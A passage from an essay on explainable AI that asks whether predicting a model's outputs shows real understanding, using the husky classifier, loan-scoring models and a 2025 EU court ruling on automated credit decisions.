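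2. The explanation therefore contains no information about the right answer beyond what is in the model and the input.
3. The model's output is already the best guess that the model can provide.
4. Someone who knows nothing about the task can do no better than accept that output, with or without the explanation.

One example is an alien who doesn't know any human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the connection is correct.

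The husky experiment worked because the students already knew that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf, so they could conclude from the explanation that the classifier was unreliable. Someone who had never heard of huskies or wolves might have thought that pale ground was a valid way to identify a wolf.

The third step of the argument is open to question. Suppose the bank's model refuses one applicant who is 1 point short and another who is 10 points short. The first refusal is probably more likely to be a mistake. A new employee could use an explanation that gives the margin to decide which case to check, even if she knew nothing about lending and knew only that models tend to go wrong in close cases. The theorem may still hold if she has to judge each refusal "right" or "wrong", because both could still be more likely right than wrong. But in practice she can ask a colleague to look at the doubtful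 one.

Intuitions can also mislead people. In research on fake hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The word was a useful clue because the fake reviews in that collection were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people, however, would call the word irrelevant and distrust the model. Chen and colleagues suggest telling people how accurate the model is when it relies on "Chicago", which gives them direct information about its errors.

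In one set of experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when researchers removed participants' intuitions about the task. They also agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. That is sensible if the intuitions are good, but it also means that people can agree with the model because the explanation is plausible.

### Prediction without understanding

A person can predict a model's decisions perfectly and still understand very little about how it makes them. Suppose a bank's model scores each applicant from 0 to 10 on income and on savings, counts income double, and ignores age. There are then only $11\times11=121$ kinds of applicant. A clerk with a printed table of all 121 decisions will never make a wrong prediction. She will also pass a counterfactual test, because she can look up what would have happened if an applicant had saved more. But she may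 not have noticed that income counts double.

A researcher can only expose this by asking questions that the table doesn't answer. If the bank raises the pass mark from 12 to 14, someone who knows the rule can work out the new decisions, but the clerk needs a new table. Such tables are impractical for large models, since nobody could list every possible photograph, but people can still predict a model's answer from its answers to similar inputs. Before reading any explanation, participants in Hong and Roth's experiment correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers to questions altered only by replacing a word such as "all" with "some". Many expected the same answer that GPT-4 had given to the original question.

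People can also understand a model and still predict it badly. Those who saw the eight-feature formula knew exactly what the model relied on but predicted it badly, probably because the arithmetic was tedious. A calculator would have improved their scores without teaching them anything about apartments or the model. When chance affects the output, even complete understanding doesn't make perfect prediction possible. Someone who knows that the language model will answer "no" about subletting 3% of the time can't predict when this will happen, so it is fairer to ask them for the probability than for the next word.

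A test of prediction should include new inputs on which rival explanations disagree. If 95 of 100 test photographs show either snow or dark grass and the other five show sand, a person who thinks the husky classifier relies on snow can score almost as well as one who knows it relies on pale backgrounds, because the two explanations lead to different predictions only for the sand. The researcher should also ask what the output depended on and what would change if someone altered the model. She has to check separately whether the explanation is faithful to the model, because, as Hong and Roth acknowledge, an unfaithful explanation can still improve predictions.

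### Different readers need different tests

Páez judges understanding by how successfully people use a system, so the right test depends on what they are trying to do. Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, cites Keil's distinction between several reasons people may want an explanation, which are to anticipate similar events, to find out why something failed so they can repair it, or to justify a decision to somebody else. Simulatability directly measures success only at anticipating similar events.

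A developer wants to find and correct the model's errors. She usually knows the right answers for her test cases, so understanding the model better also helps her predict where it will go wrong. A researcher could plant a flaw, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and then check whether the developer finds it and whether her fix works on new photographs.

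A doctor trying to make the right diagnosis can already see the model's output for her patient, so being able to predict it may not matter much. A better test is whether doctors who see the output and the explanation diagnose more accurately than doctors who see only the output, especially when the model is wrong. The apartment experiments suggest that researchers shouldn't assume the answer.

According to Chen and colleagues, a refused loan applicant may care most about whether the model made a mistake and how she can appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar case in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, notes that the contract would have cost only €10 a month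 and that the customer's credit score was good.

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer "to understand and challenge the automated decision". The company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used, according to the legal news service MLex in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. In March, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to alert the trade association for financial service providers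 to the judgment.

To challenge a decision, people need more than the ability to predict it. For example, the formula for applicants under 25 predicts every decision about them but leaves out the age rule, so it gives the 24-year-old no reason to object to that rule. A printout of the model's weights would contain the rule, but she would be unlikely to find it.

A researcher could test whether explanations help people find errors by giving volunteers the files of refused applicants, some containing an error such as someone else's missed payment. All the volunteers would see the refusal, but only half would see the explanation, and the researcher would count how many in each group found the error. She should also ask how sure they are that the refusal was fair. An explanation that makes people surer without helping them find errors would discourage applicants who have good grounds to appeal.
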